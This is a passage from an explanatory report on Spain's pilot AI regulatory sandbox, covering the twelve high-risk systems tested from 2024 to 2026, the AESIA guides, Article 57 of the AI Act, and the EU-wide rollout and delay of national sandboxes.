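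Some small businesses applied despite the lack of a subsidy. At the end of the pilot, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation counted 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups among the applicants, but nobody recorded how many firms decided they could not afford to apply. When it finally opened the call, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) accepted part of the start-ups' case by acknowledging that small firms and start-ups usually find it harder to bear the cost of putting high-risk systems on the market.

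## The pilot in operation and the spread of sandboxes, 2024 to 2026

The Secretariat of State opened the call for applications in late December 2024, more than two years after the date originally set for the first tests. Companies had until 30 January 2025 to apply, and 44 providers did. A similar number of organisations, 52, had registered an interest in October 2023, though they may not have been the same ones.

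### The twelve systems

On 3 April 2025 the government provisionally chose 12 high-risk systems, just over one in four. It wanted a variety of products so that officials could see what the AI Act would mean in different fields. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) lists them under seven sectors, with no more than two in each: access to essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

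According to Ahern, the product's degree of innovation or technological complexity counted for 20 per cent of an applicant's marks. She thinks regulators are poorly equipped to judge innovation, and notes that ranking firms by it tends to draw complaints that officials are picking winners.

Both employment systems match people with work. Adevinta Jobs entered a feature of the job site InfoJobs that scores how well a candidate's CV fits a vacancy. Shakers, one of the start-ups that had complained about the burden in 2023, entered its tool for matching freelancers with projects. The other two, Deale and TalentFY, are not on the list, because either they did not apply or the government did not choose them.

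Herta Security's entry, BioSurveillance, is video surveillance software that recognises several faces at once in a moving crowd. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Even if BioSurveillance meets every requirement for a high-risk system, police customers may therefore still be barred from using it live in public.

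Airbus entered an assistant that answers operators' questions about a chosen document of standard operating instructions. It runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, but its narrow purpose makes accuracy easier to define, since a tester can check each answer against the instructions. The reason such an assistant would be high-risk is less obvious, and the ministry did not explain it when it announced the list.

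Official accounts disagree about the number of small firms. In April 2025 the ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups, including a French organisation, to attend the first meeting. In June 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública wrote that the 44 applications came from 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups, plus a French company. The English version, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026), leaves out the French company.

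Neither version can be literally correct, because 12 providers cannot account for 24 firms, and 25 firms could not have submitted 44 applications when each could enter only one system. The figures probably refer to the smaller firms among the applicants, with large companies, research centres and public bodies making up the rest. The ministry did not identify any of the 12 chosen providers as French.

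### Training, adaptation and verification

The Secretariat of State chaired the first meeting in April 2025, with the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, alongside it. The companies received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally completed the decree's self-assessment, which had no effect outside the sandbox. A group of technical advisers answered their questions. Ahern notes that Spain's data protection agency and medicines agency also took part. The medicines agency's help was relevant to three of the products: a platform for treating sleep problems, an automated telephone service that monitors patients, and a program that estimates the risk of diabetes and other metabolic diseases.

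The pilot closed in Madrid on 12 June 2026, about 14 months after it began. The 2022 plan had allowed nine to fifteen months for the work, which was a reasonable estimate, but its planned start date was unrealistic.

Eleven of the twelve systems received diplomas. The ministry's closing note did not name the twelfth or explain its absence. The April list was provisional, so the company may have withdrawn before the work began. It may also have given up later, or failed to correct its problems within the three months the decree allowed. The reason would greatly affect how to judge the pilot, and if the system failed a check, other companies would have found an account of the failure useful.

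The note gives equally little detail about what the other 11 learned, and does not describe any changes companies made to their products. Its cost figure of €4.3 million is the same as the 2022 budget, so it may be what the government set aside rather than what it spent. That is roughly €390,000 for each system that finished, although the money presumably also paid for guides that anyone can use.

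### The guides

AESIA published its guides to the AI Act in December 2025, as Marcelin records, two years after the end of the period promised at the launch. They explain the requirements for high-risk systems, which the participants were working through. The companies had started from drafts, and the ministry says the pilot developed and improved the guides. This was a sensible way to write them, because a company that has to apply an instruction to its own product soon finds out whether it is clear.

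The December guides appeared six months before the pilot ended, so they could not include everything the companies learned during the final checks. At the closing event, AESIA said it would publish and circulate technical and good-practice guides from the programme. The Spanish note lists both publication and circulation as next steps, while the English one mentions only circulation, so it is unclear how much of the good-practice material had already been published. Ahern describes an earlier plan to use the first group's results in a report on best practice.

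Delays to the European standards made the guides more useful. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the harmonised standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research has kept up to date. The ministry therefore presents the guides as a practical reference for the time being. It had also said in April 2025 that they would help to influence European standards, which was still possible at the end of 2026 because most of the standards were unfinished.

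The plans announced at the launch also included methods that national authorities could use to supervise companies. The ministry's closing note discusses guides for companies but does not mention such methods.

### What the adopted AI Act gives a participant

Article 57 of the adopted AI Act keeps the exit report and the protection from fines that negotiators had added to the draft by 2022. The report describes the company's activities, the results and the lessons learned. The company can also get written proof of the activities it completed. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before they go on sale, must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

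The protection covers only fines under the AI Act, and only for participants that act in good faith. The authorities can still find that these participants broke the Act, and all participants remain liable for harm to others, as in the 2021 proposal. An authority that suspends or stops the tests because of a serious risk must inform the AI Office.

The Act's provisions on sandboxes took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the pilot closed, so they did not apply to the Spanish participants. Under the decree, those companies received only a certificate of participation and a report on their results.

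Even under Article 57, a participant gets no presumption of conformity, which would require a supervisor to treat the product as compliant unless there was evidence that it was not. Ahern sets out the arguments on both sides. Legal scholars who want a closer link between exit reports and conformity assessment argue that it would spare companies duplicate work. Critics of financial sandboxes warn of "risk-washing", in which a firm uses its time with the regulator to make a product look safer than it is. The law also requires notified bodies to be independent, and having to accept a sandbox's conclusions would make them less independent.

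The case for withholding certification seems stronger, at least for now. Sandbox officials would be certifying products while most of the standards are still missing, and a company can retrain its system soon after leaving the sandbox. Companies that assess their own products would gain little from certification, though makers of medical devices would gain more. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox would give companies an assurance of compliance and leave formal approval to notified bodies.

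### Whether companies will come and authorities can cope

Ahern doubts that a sandbox on these terms will attract many companies. A company has to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who may also be dealing with its competitors, and who may find faults it would rather fix in private. In return it gets no relief from the rules. Companies can instead ask the AI Office's help desk or pay for private testing. Once the standards exist, they can also follow those and gain a presumption of conformity, which a sandbox cannot give. Advisers have told Ahern that large firms may prefer to use their own lawyers.

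Spain's experience only partly supports this worry. The call drew nearly four applicants for each place, although it offered no money and stayed open for little more than a month. But the companies applied when there were no standards to follow, and the first places in a new scheme bring publicity that later ones may not. Larger firms could lose interest when the standards arrive, though free advice would still be useful to a start-up with no compliance staff.

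Her concern about capacity looks better founded. Sandbox staff need to understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and must work with the regulators of every field a product falls under. In Spain, 11 systems completed the pilot after 14 months of work, on a budget of millions. The AI Act requires sandboxes to keep up with demand. Given the share of applicants Spain admitted, that would have required a scheme almost four times as large.

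She also fears that each country will interpret the Act differently. One authority might accept an override button as human oversight, while another might ask for trials with recruiters. Companies would then have a reason to choose the more lenient sandbox, and a product that satisfied one country's officials might not satisfy another's. The standards could later contradict both countries' interpretations. Ahern asks the Commission and the AI Board, on which all member states sit, to set common rules quickly, but she does not want a single EU sandbox to replace the national ones.

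### From an invitation to a duty

In 2022 the Commission had invited other countries to follow or join the Spanish pilot. The adopted AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, on its own or with others.

In June 2025 Ahern found only one sandbox in operation, Spain's. Five countries (Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) were carrying out plans, and four (Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had declared their intentions. Another 16, including France, Germany and Italy, had announced no detailed plans. These figures add up to 26 because they omit Greece. Ahern saw no sign that any countries were preparing a joint sandbox, which would have been the closest equivalent to the pan-European scheme mentioned at the launch.

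Germany had no detailed plan, but its Federal Network Agency began a simulated AI sandbox in May 2025 and produced a final report in March 2026.

The Commission was also late with its common rules on sandboxes. *A Europe's vision for AI*, a set of AI Office slides by Gross, scheduled them for completion by the third quarter of 2025. The slides also described a new AI Board subgroup on sandboxes and a two-year project to give national authorities shared guidelines, training and practical trials. The Commission published its draft rules only in December 2025, and its *Regulatory Sandboxes* invited comments until 13 January 2026. By then, governments were supposed to be setting up sandboxes that had to open within seven months.

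In July 2026 the EU gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open a sandbox. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's note, dates the amending regulation to 8 July and its publication to 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Judging by the ministry's sector labels, eight of the 12 Spanish systems belong to the first group and four to the second. Their makers had prepared for rules that Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, expected to apply from August 2026, and that will now apply at least 16 months later.

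The Commission adopted the common rules on 10 November 2026, five months after the Spanish pilot closed. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the preamble, which addresses several of Ahern's complaints. Authorities are to use common selection criteria and templates and recognise each other's sandbox results. Any exit reports they publish should be in an official EU language, if possible one that many foreign companies understand. The preamble also restates that leaving a sandbox brings no presumption of conformity.

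The preamble is more open than the Spanish decree, which has a residence rule. Under the preamble, any provider covered by the Act should be able to apply, and small firms get priority if they have an office or branch anywhere in the EU. Small firms will normally pay no fee, though start-ups will still have to pay their own engineers. Larger firms may have to cover the authority's actual costs.

The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for systems that the Commission itself supervises. The law firm CMS, writing before the amendment passed, expected it to open in 2028. Most of the products Spain tested fall under national authorities and would presumably stay in national sandboxes rather than move to the EU one.

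Spain has meanwhile begun to share its experience in a more modest way. In September 2026 AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania at its headquarters in A Coruña, as part of a Commission-backed project on applying the AI Act in the three countries. According to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026), the visitors learned about AESIA's supervision model and practical experience. The report does not mention sandboxes, but both countries had been preparing their own in 2025. The visit is the nearest known equivalent to the supervision methods promised in 2022. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states also compared their experiences with sandboxes at the AI Board's meeting of 18 November.

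The EU is also encouraging sandboxes outside AI, on looser terms. In early December 2026, member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general. It encourages cross-border schemes and, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), allows temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. AI companies may reasonably ask why other industries can get exemptions when they cannot. Ahern's answer is that exemptions suit sandboxes meant to help design new rules, whereas companies need help applying the AI Act's existing ones.

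### Spain's next sandbox

Like every other member state, Spain has to open a sandbox by August 2027, because its pilot has closed and cannot meet the obligation. It probably also needs a new legal basis, since the 2023 decree was to last no more than 36 months, a period that ended in November 2026.

The government approved an AI bill on 26 May 2026 that would provide one. The bill would also let authorities that supervise a particular sector create additional AI sandboxes for it. Each sandbox would have to involve the bodies that make policy for the sector and those that protect the fundamental rights concerned. This partly addresses the complaint by the consumer federation CECU that the pilot neglected the people affected by AI systems, but the required participants are public authorities, not consumers.

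At the closing event, AESIA announced that it would open new calls under the bill but gave no date. The bill still needed parliament's approval.
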